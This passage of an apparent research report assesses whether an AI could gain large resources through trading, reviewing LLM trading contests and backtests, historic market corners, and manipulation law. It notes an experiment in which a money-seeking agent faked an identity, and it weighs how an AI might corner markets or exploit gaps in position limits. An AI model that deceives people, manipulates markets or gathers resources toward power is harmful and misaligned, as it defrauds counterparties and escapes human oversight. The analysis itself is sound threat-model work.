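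| Alpha Arena, technology shares | $10,000 in each of four contests | about two weeks from 20 November 2025 | about −33% overall | ThinkAdvisor |
| Prediction Arena, Kalshi | $10,000 | 12 January to 9 March 2026 | from −31% to −16% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Prediction Arena, Polymarket | $10,000 | 9 February to 9 March 2026 | −1% on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Currencies, metals and an index | $100,000 | six weeks from April 2026 | from −15% to +10% | HKU Business School |

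Alpha Arena's first season did not compare the models' returns with the return from holding bitcoin, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's gain came from the market. Prediction markets don't need this comparison because, before fees, one trader's gain is another's loss. The average model on Kalshi lost 23% in eight weeks, so it was betting worse than the people it traded with.

These contests probably understate what the same models could do inside a trading firm. Jim Moran, who tracked 11 of the contests on his blog Flat Circle, found that the median model made money in only two. He told Bloomberg (in an article carried by ThinkAdvisor) that the agents lacked private research and good ways of placing orders, and should do better at a high-end hedge fund. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that a model needs a lot of supporting software to have even a chance.

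### Tests on past prices

Testing a model on old prices, which traders call backtesting, allows many more trials than a live contest, but the model may remember what happened. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tried to control for this with a simulated $100,000 account trading the stocks of 56 large US companies. Once a week, each model received prices and only those headlines that had already been published. Its orders were filled the next morning, and the simulation deducted trading costs, including market impact. Some runs also hid the companies' names and the dates.

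Wang tested six small and mid-sized models at trading in 91 runs, covering the crash year of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and 2 January to 11 November 2026. In 2026, with names hidden, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to +8.1%, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, returned 12.1%. In 2022 the models lost less than SPY, mainly because they held so much cash. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at its low, and they bought back late.

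To look for skill, Wang took each run's return and subtracted what its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth shares would have earned anyway. The remainder, called alpha, averaged −2.3% a year, and chance could explain every run's alpha. The models tended to buy companies with good news, yet two of them did about as well when Wang removed the headlines or swapped them for another company's.

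One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also rated the tone of each company's headlines. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.017 with returns relative to SPY over the next five days, too small to distinguish from zero. Grinold and Kahn's textbook standard for a good forecast is a correlation of 0.05. Under the square-root law, profit rises with the cube of forecast quality, so even if the 0.017 correlation were real, trading on it would earn only about a twenty-fifth as much as trading on a good forecast over the same period.

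The same model could often recall past price movements. When Wang gave it no data and asked which way shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, it was right 75% of the time, against 53% for always giving the more common answer. In a companion paper, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), Wang asked it which way shares would move when companies announced their earnings, giving it only the share's symbol and the dates. It was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before its training data ended and 53.3% of the time for later ones. An agent based on Google's Gemini made an average of 0.33% per announcement before its training cutoff and lost an average of 0.26% after it.

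Careless timing can also create a false profit. In Wang's 2026 data, a simple rule for trading on earnings headlines seemed to make 0.32% a trade when the test matched news to prices by date. The same rule lost 0.07% a trade when it had to wait until after publication, because many headlines had come out after the market closed. "Profit Mirage", a paper Sury describes in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found that the best agents lost at least half their performance when tested on data from after their training. Backtests that report huge profits from a language model deserve little trust unless they rule out both timing errors and testing on data from the model's training period.

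One system beat the index at live prices. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined language models with a rule that buys shares that have been rising. Their practice account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while SPY gained 14.4%. But the account also used fixed fallback rules, so the gain is weak evidence of the language models' skill. Buying rising shares also worked well that year without language models. In Wang's test, a simple trend-following rule made 19.0% in 2026, more than twice the best model's average.

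Language models seem better at predicting company results than share prices. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, gave ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts and a few web searches. For the fourth quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time, according to ThinkAdvisor. But a share can fall on good results if investors expected better ones.

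A stronger model may not trade better. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, gave three models, including Claude Fable 5, the same 416 situations that real trading agents had faced. The models' decisions were statistically indistinguishable in quality and about as good as random choices. The test cost $203.61 with Fable 5 and $8.25 with a Qwen model. It covered only short-term cryptocurrency trading, where better reasoning may not help much.

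The evidence is thinnest for the most capable systems. Claude Fable 5.2 is so new that any live trading record it has is only weeks long. Wang did not test any leading company's strongest model.

### Funds, brokers and public use

Outside tests, thousands of people have let language models trade for them. Barton and colleagues, who work for a company that runs such agents, described 3,505 accounts that the company's customers funded with real cryptocurrency in February and March 2026. The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes, for 21 days. Only 16% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Each trade cost 2.3%, so 30 trades with the whole account would use up half the money even if prices never moved.

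The company's later agents mostly traded practice accounts on Hyperliquid, the exchange that Alpha Arena first used. In one week of August 2026, 15% of them were ahead, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders there. The sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well ordinary traders did. Even without fees, the agents would have lost about $148,000 by late July, so fees were not the main problem. The agents typically used fivefold leverage regardless of how volatile prices were. About half of the positions that were up by at least 3% at some point in the first day ended in a loss.

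The records of funds that let AI choose investments don't show that AI beats an index either. The AI Powered Equity ETF, which began using IBM's Watson software to pick US shares in 2017, trailed the S&P 500 over its first five years. Watson was far less capable than today's models, so this is weak evidence about them. ThinkAdvisor's article also cites Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, who tracks AI trading bots and had not yet seen one with a lasting edge.

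Brokers have begun offering trading through AI agents despite poor results. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists several launches within about three months. Public, an investing app, began offering agents on 31 March 2026. Robinhood let customers connect AI agents to share-trading accounts on 27 May, Coinbase offered a version for cryptocurrency on 11 June, and SoFi followed later that month.

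An AI agent can therefore already access markets lawfully, though only through a customer's account. Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit the agents, and that customers bear all the risk. On 23 June, seven Democratic members of Congress sent 13 questions to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, and requested answers by 31 July. They asked when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades at once.

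Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden has said that financial rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that people could not realistically approve every action the agents take. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms used AI agents, though many used them in areas with less risk than trading.

Professional traders do not expect AI agents to replace them soon. They cited the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026). Traders have an obvious interest in believing that they are hard to replace. Neither reason implies that the agents forecast badly, and a firm that trades only its own money on an exchange has less need of relationships.

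An AI acting for itself would also need some starting money. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a 2026 experiment in which two agents started with nothing and had to earn money to keep running. Another language model simulated the internet, email and a bitcoin wallet. The agents were told to make money "by any means necessary", and every $100 they earned would buy another million tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

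Neither agent earned anything, though both looked for freelance work, surveys and rewards for finding software bugs. The agent with a budget of 10,000 tokens refused to cheat, but the one with a million invented a name, birthday and address for a website that asked for its real identity, which might have been fraud on a real site. Both suspected that they were in a simulation, and there were only two runs, so the experiment is weak evidence of how such agents would behave with real money. It is even weaker evidence of trading skill, because the agents had nothing to trade with.

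### How many years separate skill from luck

In Wang's test, an alpha measured over one year had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points. In other words, a trader with no skill would typically appear to beat or trail the market by about that much. Averaging over *T* years shrinks the error to 7.2/√*T*. By the usual rule, a result is convincing only if it is at least twice its standard error. The record must therefore last

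*T* = (14.4 ÷ alpha)² years

where alpha is the yearly percentage that the trader gains from skill. An alpha of 5% a year takes just over eight years to show up, and even then a trader who really has that much skill has only an even chance of passing the test.

If we notice a trader only because it did well, we need a stricter test of its skill. Among 1,000 traders with no skill, about 23 would pass the usual test by luck. To be equally sure that the best of 1,000 is not just lucky, its alpha must be about four standard errors above zero, which takes a track record roughly four times as long.

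| Yearly gain from skill | Record needed by one trader | Record needed by the best of 1,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52 years | 215 years |
| 5% | 8 years | 34 years |
| 10% | 2 years | 9 years |
| 100% | 8 days | 1 month |

The last row matters most for the trading route because that route needs extraordinary returns. A test too short to detect an alpha of 5% can still rule out an alpha of 100%. Wang's 91 runs are consistent with a small edge in the models tested, but they rule out anything close to doubling their money every year by picking shares.

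A trader aiming for such returns would probably take more risk. If its results were ten times as noisy as those in Wang's test, an alpha of 100% would take two years to detect instead of eight days. Alpha Arena's models used so much leverage that a gain of 22% in 17 days could easily be luck.

Skill is easier to distinguish from luck when a trader makes many small, separate bets, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. Jane Street went a decade without a losing month. If each month had been a coin toss, the chance of 120 wins in a row would have been about one in 10³⁶. An AI that made thousands of independent trades a day could prove its skill to its owner within weeks.

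The owner of a successful trading AI would have little reason to tell anyone, as Mollick argued about a superhuman AI. Izydorczyk expects that when agents' strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while". Companies that publish contests are often promoting a product. Poor public results are therefore good evidence about the agents tested, but much weaker evidence about the best private ones.

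## What happened to people who cornered markets

A trader who cannot predict prices well enough may try to control one instead, by holding so much of an asset that other people have to deal with them. Cornering a market could turn market impact from a handicap into an advantage, because the trader's buying would raise the price that others have to pay. People have tried it with gold, silver, copper, government debt and company shares. Some made money, but most of the largest attempts ended in heavy losses or a settlement with the authorities.

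### How a corner works

Suppose warehouses hold 100 tonnes of a metal that sells for $10,000 a tonne. A trader buys all of it at that price, along with futures contracts for another 60 tonnes. The people who sold those contracts have promised to deliver metal they do not own, and only the trader has any. If they pay $5,000 a tonne to get out of the contracts, the trader makes $300,000.

But the trader still has 100 tonnes of metal to sell, a problem that traders call burying the corpse. If it gets an average of $8,000 a tonne, it loses $200,000 on the metal, which leaves a profit of $100,000. In general,

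profit = *F*(*S* − *P*) − *Q*(*P* − *E*) − costs

where *F* is the quantity of futures that others pay to escape, *S* is the price at which they settle, *P* is the price the trader originally paid, *Q* is the quantity of metal left over, and *E* is the average price at which the trader finally sells it. The costs are mainly interest and storage.

A high settlement price also draws out new supply. Suppose that scrap dealers and distant warehouses send 30 tonnes in time for delivery. The short sellers buy that metal and deliver it, and the trader has to accept it at $10,000 a tonne. The trader now collects $5,000 a tonne on only 30 tonnes, for a total of $150,000. The trader also has 130 tonnes to sell at a loss of $2,000 a tonne, which comes to $260,000. Overall, the trader loses $110,000 instead of making $100,000.

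Jarrow's *Market Manipulation, Bubbles, Corners, and Short Squeezes* (1992) shows that, in theory, a trader large enough to move prices can make a riskless profit under reasonable assumptions about how prices respond. It also gives conditions that rule such profits out.

### Fourteen American corners

*Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Litov and Mei, 2006) develops a model in which corners can occur even though everyone behaves rationally, and studies real corners between 1863 and 1980. A 2004 draft covers 14 of them. The sample came mostly from a published chronology of the stock market, and the researchers dropped any case they could not verify elsewhere.

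Prices rose by an average of 3.3% a day over the ten days before a corner and the day itself, then fell by an average of 2.9% a day over the next ten days. Without two railway corners, Northwestern in 1872 and Northern Pacific in 1901, the average rise was about 2.1% a day and the average fall about 1.3%. In the successful corners, the later fall wiped out all of the unusual gains.

Trading in Northern Pacific shares also fell after the corner's peak, from an average of about 119,000 shares a day to 980. A holder who waited until after the peak to sell would have found very few buyers.

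Allen and colleagues class ten of the corners as successful, but they did not count how many made money. They define a successful corner as one in which the holder controlled almost all the shares available to trade and could dictate the price. They infer that corners were profitable from the fact that people kept attempting them until they became illegal.

The railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt seems to have profited from cornering Harlem Railway shares. He started buying them at $8 or $9, and in 1863 he made short sellers settle at $179. The following year he did it again, at $285, with some of the same opponents. By then he and his allies owned 137,000 shares, although the company had issued only 110,000. Short sellers had sold them the other 27,000 shares and could not deliver them.

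Vanderbilt reportedly considered pushing the price to $1,000, but changed his mind when he learned that this would bankrupt almost every brokerage firm on Wall Street. A trader who corners a market can collect only what the losers and their brokers are able to pay.

Other people succeeded in cornering a stock and were still ruined. Allan Ryan, who controlled the carmaker Stutz, borrowed heavily in 1920 to buy nearly all its available shares. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in them. The short sellers settled at $550 a share, but Ryan could not sell his own shares for anywhere near that price and went bankrupt in 1922. Clarence Saunders, president of the grocery chain Piggly Wiggly, also went bankrupt after he cornered its shares and the exchange delisted them in 1923.

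New supply can defeat a corner in shares too. Vanderbilt spent $7 million trying to buy control of the Erie Railroad in 1868, but Daniel Drew, one of its directors, converted a hidden issue of bonds into new shares and sold them.

### Gold: the government had more to sell

During the Civil War, the US government issued notes that it would not exchange for gold, so in 1869 a gold dollar cost more than a paper dollar. About $20 million of gold was in circulation. Jay Gould, president of the Erie Railroad, and his vice president, Jim Fisk, planned to corner the market.

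The US Treasury held about another $75 million in gold and sold some of it every week, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Gould therefore had to stop the sales. He recruited President Grant's brother-in-law and lobbied Grant himself, arguing that a high gold price would help the country. Allen and colleagues report that he built up a position of $50 million, two and a half times the gold in circulation, while the price of $100 in gold rose from $130 to $137 in paper money.

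Gould began to suspect that the government would step in, so he secretly started selling while urging his friends to buy at any price. On 24 September the price of gold reached about $160. The Treasury then sold $4 million of gold, and the price fell to $130 within minutes, according to EBSCO's *Black Friday (1869)*. The sale was small compared with Gould's position, but it showed buyers that the Treasury might sell the rest of its gold.

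The crash bankrupted several old brokerage firms. Oxford University Press (2013) says that Gould "made a killing" because he had sold most of his gold, though how much he kept after the lawsuits that followed is uncertain. Fisk escaped much of the cost by disowning purchases that a broker had made for him. A corner can therefore fail and still enrich the person who planned it, if someone else holds the asset when its price falls.

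### Silver: margin calls and new rules

Nelson Bunker Hunt and his brother Herbert, sons of a Texas oil billionaire, began buying silver in the early 1970s, when it cost about $2 an ounce. *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (SEC, 1982) reports that they and a company they partly controlled held 123 million ounces in July 1979 and 195 million by the start of 1980, or about 15% of estimated world stocks. Over the same months, the price rose from $9 to about $35. It passed $50 on 17 January 1980, when the holding was worth more than $9.8 billion on paper.

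About half of the position was in futures, so each $1 rise in the price brought the Hunts almost $97 million in cash. They had withdrawn about $1.4 billion by the end of 1979. If the price fell, they would have to pay that money back.

The exchanges raised margins and limited how many contracts a trader could hold. On 21 January, Comex, a New York metals exchange, began allowing speculators only to close existing silver positions. Silver fell by about $10 the next day, to $34. Two weeks later, Comex raised the deposit required on positions as large as the Hunts' from $30,000 to $60,000 a contract. Meanwhile, factories were using less silver and other owners were selling theirs to take advantage of the high price.

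The Hunts kept buying. In January, they agreed to pay more than $1 billion for another 28.5 million ounces of silver from the metals company Engelhard, with $434 million due on 31 March. Their silver-related loans rose from $522 million in mid-January to $1.4 billion in late March, and several banks refused to lend them more. Barclays worried, among other things, that if the Hunts defaulted, selling so much silver would push the price too low for the proceeds to repay the loan.

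By 27 March, silver had fallen to $10.80 and the Hunts had stopped meeting margin calls. They owed about $1.75 billion, not counting those calls. Some of the country's largest brokers faced serious losses because they had guaranteed the Hunts' contracts without knowing how much silver the family held elsewhere. A group of banks eventually lent $1.1 billion to the family's oil company, Placid, to refinance the debts. The Los Angeles Times article *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80* put the family's apparent loss at more than $1 billion. Both brothers filed for bankruptcy in 1988.

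The Hunts complained that some of the exchange governors who changed the rules had bet against silver, or worked for employers that had. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, found no proof of a conflict of interest. Even so, anyone who tries to corner a futures market depends on rules that people betting against them may help to write.

### Treasury notes: an easy exit but a small prize

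Someone who corners US government debt avoids most of the exit problem, because the government repays the debt in full on a fixed date. The investment bank Salomon Brothers took advantage of this in 1991. Its head of government bond trading, Paul Mozer, used several accounts to win almost all of the two-year notes auctioned on 22 May, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

Dealers often sell Treasury notes before an auction and must then deliver notes from that exact issue. If they cannot buy enough, they borrow the notes by lending the owner cash at an unusually low interest rate. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* gives an example in which dealers earn 4.25% on that cash instead of 5.75%. On $1 billion of notes, this difference would be worth about $41,000 a day to the owner.

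The Department of Justice alleged that Salomon and others agreed to hold notes back from the market. Together they controlled essentially all the notes available to lend in June and part of July. But the notes' yield was visibly out of line with the yields on similar debt, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York soon began asking questions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fed Investigating Rumors of ‘Squeeze’ on Bond Sales*.

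Salomon settled this and other claims for $290 million and replaced its chairman. The settlement included a $27.5 million forfeiture, which the Department of Justice tied to profits from the alleged conspiracy. If that figure is close to what Salomon earned, it made only tens of millions of dollars from controlling almost a whole issue of government debt. An ordinary investor can always buy a different Treasury note, so the squeeze hurts only people who owe that particular one.

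### Copper: a corner to hide old losses

Yasuo Hamanaka, the chief copper trader at the Japanese company Sumitomo, had hidden losses from earlier trades. He and an American copper merchant decided to recover them by raising the world price of copper. By September 1995, they held contracts for nearly 2 million tonnes and controlled about half the copper in the London Metal Exchange's warehouses, according to the CFTC's *In the Matter of Global Minerals & Metals Corp*.

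They then demanded delivery. By 24 November, their accounts at the broker Merrill Lynch held 93% of the copper in the warehouses. Merrill had provided more than half a billion dollars in financing. Some of its staff had realised that the traders had no commercial need for the metal, but Merrill kept financing them and itself profited from the distorted prices. Lenders can therefore keep a corner going while it is profitable, as well as bring one down, as the Hunts found.

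High prices drew copper from warehouses in Arizona to one in California that belonged to the London exchange's network. CFTC's *In the Matter of Sumitomo Corporation* states that Sumitomo made substantial profits by selling and lending copper at inflated prices. But it still had a dominant position when the scheme was discovered in the spring of 1996. An offshore bank sent Sumitomo trading records that did not match the company's books, according to The Northern Miner's *Collapse of copper price wreaks havoc on LME*, and Hamanaka confessed on 5 June. CFTC (1996) said that its investigation had been running for more than seven months.

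Copper fell from about $2,800 a tonne to below $2,000 after Sumitomo announced Hamanaka's dismissal. A fall of $800 would cost $1.6 billion on a position of 2 million tonnes. Sumitomo reported losses of $2.6 billion, which probably included some from before the corner. It also paid $150 million to settle the US case (CFTC, 1998). A Japanese court sentenced Hamanaka to eight years in prison.

### Nickel: the exchange cancelled the trades

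A squeeze can also happen without proof that anyone planned it. In early 2022, the Chinese metals company Tsingshan had a short position of more than 150,000 tonnes of nickel, much of it through banks. The company produced a lot of nickel, but most of it was not pure enough to deliver on the London Metal Exchange.

Russia was a major producer of the purer kind of nickel, and its invasion of Ukraine made buyers fear a shortage. The price rose from about $29,000 a tonne on Friday 4 March to $48,000 on Monday. Early on Tuesday it passed $100,000, as short sellers and their brokers rushed to buy.

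The exchange stopped nickel trading and cancelled all of that day's nickel trades, which were worth about $12 billion. It feared that its clearing house would otherwise have to demand nearly $20 billion in extra margin, which could have bankrupted several members. Tsingshan's banks agreed not to close the company's position while it arranged to reduce it. Tsingshan reportedly lost about $1 billion, far less than it would have lost at Tuesday's prices.

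Traders who had sold nickel at the top lost their profits. The hedge fund Elliott sued the exchange for about $456 million and Jane Street sued for about $15 million, but English courts ruled against them in 2023 and 2024. Vanderbilt had chosen for himself not to bankrupt Wall Street's brokers, whereas the nickel exchange made the equivalent choice on behalf of everyone in the market.

### Two fights for control of a company

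Two of the best-known corners began when someone wanted a company's voting shares. The buyers did not need to resell their shares, so they were less exposed to the losses that can come from selling after a corner. They still had to pay for the shares and then use them to gain control of the company.

#### Northern Pacific, 1901

James J. Hill, the largest shareholder in the Northern Pacific railway, had used it to take over a smaller line that threatened his rival Edward Harriman. Harriman responded by trying to buy Northern Pacific itself. His banker, Jacob Schiff, quietly bought most of the preferred shares, which carried the same voting rights as common shares, and enough common shares for an overall majority, according to American Heritage's *Jacob Schiff and Northern Pacific Corner*.

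Hill's side could still win, because the company could retire the preferred shares at the start of 1902, which would leave the common shareholders in charge. So from 6 May, Hill's banker, J. P. Morgan, set out to buy another 150,000 common shares. According to Allen and colleagues, the price rose from $114 to $147 in five days, and short sellers bet that it would fall. But neither group of buyers wanted to sell, and on 9 May the short sellers realised they could not find enough shares. The price went from $170 to $1,000 in a day. Other railway shares fell by 7.7% as people sold whatever they could to raise cash.

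The two groups let the short sellers settle at $150, so neither made the enormous gains that had seemed possible at the top price. Neither had clear control of the railway, and in November they put their interests into a joint $400 million company, as EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules Against Northern Securities* describes. The Supreme Court ordered the company's breakup in 1904, and the way the shares were returned to investors left Hill's group in control of Northern Pacific, even though Harriman had bought a majority of the votes.

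#### Volkswagen, 2008

Porsche, then a small maker of sports cars, spent several years buying shares in the much larger Volkswagen. On 26 October 2008, it revealed that it owned 42.6% of Volkswagen's voting shares and had options linked to another 31.5%. The options would pay cash, but the banks that had sold them probably owned shares as a hedge. The German state of Lower Saxony owned just over 20% and had no plans to sell. That left less than 6% of the shares for other buyers, while short sellers had borrowed and sold about 12%.

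Volkswagen's share price rose from about €210 to more than €1,000 in two trading days, and it briefly became the world's most valuable company. Porsche then offered to close options on up to 5% of the shares, so the banks could sell some to short sellers who needed them. The price fell by almost half the next day.

Porsche had made billions on its options and seemed close to taking over Volkswagen. But it had borrowed more than €9 billion, and banks were reluctant to lend during the financial crisis. Lower Saxony could also block major decisions with its 20% stake in Volkswagen, which kept Porsche from freely using Volkswagen's cash. The value of Porsche's options fell with Volkswagen's share price, and Porsche reported a pre-tax loss of €4.4 billion for the year to July 2009.

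The takeover then failed. Porsche's chief executive lost his job, and Volkswagen bought the sports-car business in two stages between 2009 and 2012. But the Porsche and Piëch families, who controlled Porsche's holding company, kept just over half of Volkswagen's votes. The corner ended badly for the managers who had planned it but left the families in control of both carmakers.

This result is the most encouraging of the seven for a trader who wants power. However, the families already had a profitable company, a long connection with Volkswagen and the legal right to own shares. Their holding company also had to sell the sports-car business to survive its debts.

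### Could a better planner have succeeded?

Some of these failures came from mistakes that an AI might avoid. The table separates these mistakes from limits that a better planner would still face.

| Case | Avoidable mistakes | Limits that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | depending on a president's relative | the Treasury had more gold than the market |
| Northern Pacific | starting a bidding war without secure control | short sellers could not pay $1,000 a share |
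| Silver | heavy borrowing, withdrawing gains, buying more near the top | exchanges could change the rules, and few people wanted so much silver |
| Treasury notes | breaking auction and competition rules | similar notes kept the possible profit small |
| Copper | trying to recover hidden losses | new copper arrived, and selling would lower the price |
| Volkswagen | borrowing too much before a credit crisis | Lower Saxony could block major decisions |
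| Nickel | none by a known planner | the exchange could cancel trades that its members could not afford |

The Hunts made the clearest errors. If they had kept their $1.4 billion of withdrawn gains in cash and turned down the Engelhard deal, they could have met margin calls for longer. They might have made a large profit by selling in January. A patient AI with no debts would not have to sell at the bottom, and one that did borrow could estimate how much more its lenders would tolerate.

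An AI that cornered a market would still need someone to sell to. The Hunts' silver was worth $9.8 billion only at a price that their own buying had helped push up. Gould got out in time because his friends were still buying, and a trader with a larger share of the market has fewer people to sell to. An AI might be better at finding buyers, but it could easily commit fraud if it misled them about its plans.

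The rules have also changed. After the Stutz corner, the New York Stock Exchange gave itself the power to postpone deliveries. In the sample studied by Allen and colleagues, only two later corners involved shares, and one was unplanned. Futures exchanges now routinely limit the size of positions, and deliberately cornering a market to create an artificial price is illegal manipulation. A lawful trader could benefit from a corner it caused by accident, as in Northern Pacific, but could hardly rely on such accidents for regular profits.

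Even a perfect exit from one of these corners would have produced far less than $1 trillion. The Hunts' entire holding at its highest price was worth about 1% of that. Larger markets contain more money, but cornering them takes more money and regulators watch them more closely. A trader could try many small corners instead. Vanderbilt caught some of the same opponents twice in nine months, so people do not always learn quickly. But each success would warn other short sellers and give the authorities another reason to investigate.

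### Corners that nobody found

The historical record leaves out any corner that nobody noticed. A trader who squeezed an obscure market for a few million dollars and then stopped might leave no evidence beyond an odd week of prices. Even large schemes can last for years before anyone discovers them. The CFTC believed that Sumitomo's conduct in 1995 and 1996 was part of a much longer scheme.

Famous cases probably make corners look less profitable than they are, because quiet successes are harder to find than spectacular collapses. This bias matters less for a trader seeking decisive power, because a corner that made hundreds of billions of dollars would be hard to hide. The money would have to come from people who had that much to lose, and they would want to investigate their losses.

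## Where lawful trading ends and manipulation begins

A trader may lawfully place a large order knowing that it will move the price. In the United States, genuine trades usually become manipulation only when the trader makes them to create a false price or mislead other people. The trader's reasons are therefore important, but they are hard to establish when a computer model chose the trades.

### The American rules

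The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers shares and bonds. Section 9 bans sham trades, such as selling shares to oneself, and real trades that move a price if they are made to get others to buy or sell. Section 10(b) bans any "manipulative or deceptive device" that breaks the SEC's rules. The Commodity Exchange Act covers futures and most swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. It bans manipulating or cornering a market, and in 2010 Congress added a ban on fraud that closely copies section 10(b).

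In a classic commodity manipulation case, the CFTC has to prove that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the trader caused the artificial price, and that the trader specifically intended to cause it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, listed these elements in *United States v. Phillips* (2025).

A trader with hundreds of billions of dollars could influence most prices, and regulators could see from its order records what it bought and when. So a manipulation case against it would depend mostly on whether the price was artificial and whether the trader intended to make it so. A price is artificial if it does not reflect genuine supply and demand. This definition is hard to apply, because someone who buys a lot of copper really has increased the demand for copper. Regulators often compare the suspect price with the prices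 of similar goods, or with prices in other places or at later dates.

Having market power is not an offence. In 1982, the CFTC dismissed a case against an Indiana farm cooperative that had held out for a high price during a corn shortage. It reasoned that traders may pursue their own interests as long as they are not trying to create an artificial price. A trader who happens to own the only available metal in a shortage can therefore ask a high price for it, but buying up the metal to cause the shortage is illegal. The Second Circuit noted that the older ban on price manipulation still covers abuse of market power even when there is no fraud.

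### Europe relies less on intent

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation mainly by a trade's effect. A trade or order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it holds a price at an artificial level. Traders have a defence if they had a legitimate reason and followed a practice that the regulator accepts. The regulation also specifically bans gaining a dominant position over supply or demand in a way that fixes prices or creates unfair trading conditions.

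A European regulator can fine a company without proving intent, although criminal cases generally require it. Each country must set the maximum fine for a company to at least €15 million or 15% of the company's yearly revenue.

| Rule | Must the price be artificial? | What must the trader have intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9 (real trades) | no, but the trades must move the price or create activity | to get others to buy or sell |
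| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b) | no | to deceive or manipulate |
| Commodity Exchange Act, fraud | no | to deceive, though recklessness can be enough in a civil case |
| Commodity Exchange Act, price manipulation | yes | to create the artificial price |
| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing | no | to cancel an order before anyone accepts it |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | no, a misleading signal is enough | nothing, if the penalty is a fine |

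An AI system that dominated a market by accident would face more legal risk in Europe than in the United States, because a European regulator could start with the trading's effect on the price, while an American prosecutor would have to prove intent to manipulate.

### Position limits

Position limits cap how many futures contracts a trader may hold, so regulators can enforce them without proving intent to manipulate or waiting for a price to move. CFTC rules adopted in 2020 set limits for 25 physical commodity contracts, including wheat, gold and crude oil. In the last weeks of a contract, when buyers can demand delivery, the cap is at most a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply. Exchanges also set their own limits.

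A cap of this size would make the earlier example of a corner in 100 tonnes of metal unprofitable. With futures for only 25 tonnes instead of 60, the trader would collect $125,000 from the short sellers instead of $300,000. The trader would still lose $200,000 selling the metal, for a net loss of $75,000 instead of a $100,000 profit.

The caps do not limit how much physical metal a trader can own, and a company that uses futures to protect a real business can get an exemption. There is no similar cap on how many of a company's shares one investor may buy.

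The CFTC adds together accounts that the same person controls, so a person cannot avoid the cap by giving a thousand AI agents one account each. It is less clear what would happen if a thousand strangers used copies of the same agent and every copy decided to buy wheat. Together they could hold far more than the cap, even though none had exceeded it or made any agreement with the others.

### Real trades with no lie

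The hardest cases involve a trader who tells no lies and makes only genuine trades. Two American rulings, one for the trader and one against, show roughly where such trading becomes manipulation.

In 2010, the Chicago trading firm DRW began buying an interest-rate contract that it thought was too cheap. The contract's daily cash payments made it worth more than the ordinary swap it imitated, and other traders had apparently missed this. Each afternoon, the clearing house set an official price that determined how much one side paid the other. Almost nobody traded the contract, so bids could affect this price, and DRW regularly placed high bids shortly before it was set.

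The CFTC sued DRW. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), the agency argued that DRW knew nobody else was on the platform and was in effect "yelling into an empty pit". The agency alleged that DRW made at least $20 million in unlawful profits.

Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW in November 2018. According to FinanceFeeds' *CFTC not to appeal NY Court ruling in market manipulation case*, he found that DRW honestly wanted to trade at the prices it bid and believed that the resulting official prices reflected supply and demand. WilmerHale's *Court Again Rejects a CFTC Manipulation Claim* (2018) quotes his best-known remark, that it is "not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties in a swap transaction". Aitan Goelman, a former head of enforcement at the CFTC, criticized the ruling in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC* (2019), pointing out that Wilson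 had admitted trying to move the price and had succeeded.

This ruling greatly benefits a trader whose advantage is intelligence. Such a trader may legally understand a contract better than its inventors, bid what it thinks the contract is worth, and profit when those bids raise the price.

The other trader, Neil Phillips, ran a British hedge fund, Glen Point Capital. In October 2017, the fund paid about $2 million for an option that would pay $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand at any moment before it expired in early January. The dollar got as low as 12.52 in December and then rose. In the early hours of 26 December, when most markets were closed, Phillips had a banker sell dollars for rand at whatever price buyers offered. The banker sold $725 million in less than an hour. When the dollar touched 12.499 rand, Phillips immediately told the banker to stop.

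Phillips's option let him profit from market impact, which is usually a cost to traders. The dollar soon recovered to 12.545 rand. Even if he had sold every dollar at 12.499, he would have lost only about $2.7 million by buying them all back at 12.545. Such large purchases would have raised the rate further, but the option was due to pay him $20 million. An AI that sought only profit would find many opportunities like this, because options and similar contracts are available on most major prices.

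A jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud. The trial judge had told the jurors that Phillips had to have made his trades in order to move the exchange rate and to defraud whoever owed the $20 million. Knowing that the trades would move the rate was not enough. If a trader has both an honest and a dishonest reason, the trades are lawful as long as the honest reason alone would have led to the same trades at the same time. Phillips's side argued that he could have wanted the rand to replace the bet he would lose when the option paid out. But he had written in messages that his aim was to get through 12.50, which made this argument hard to believe.

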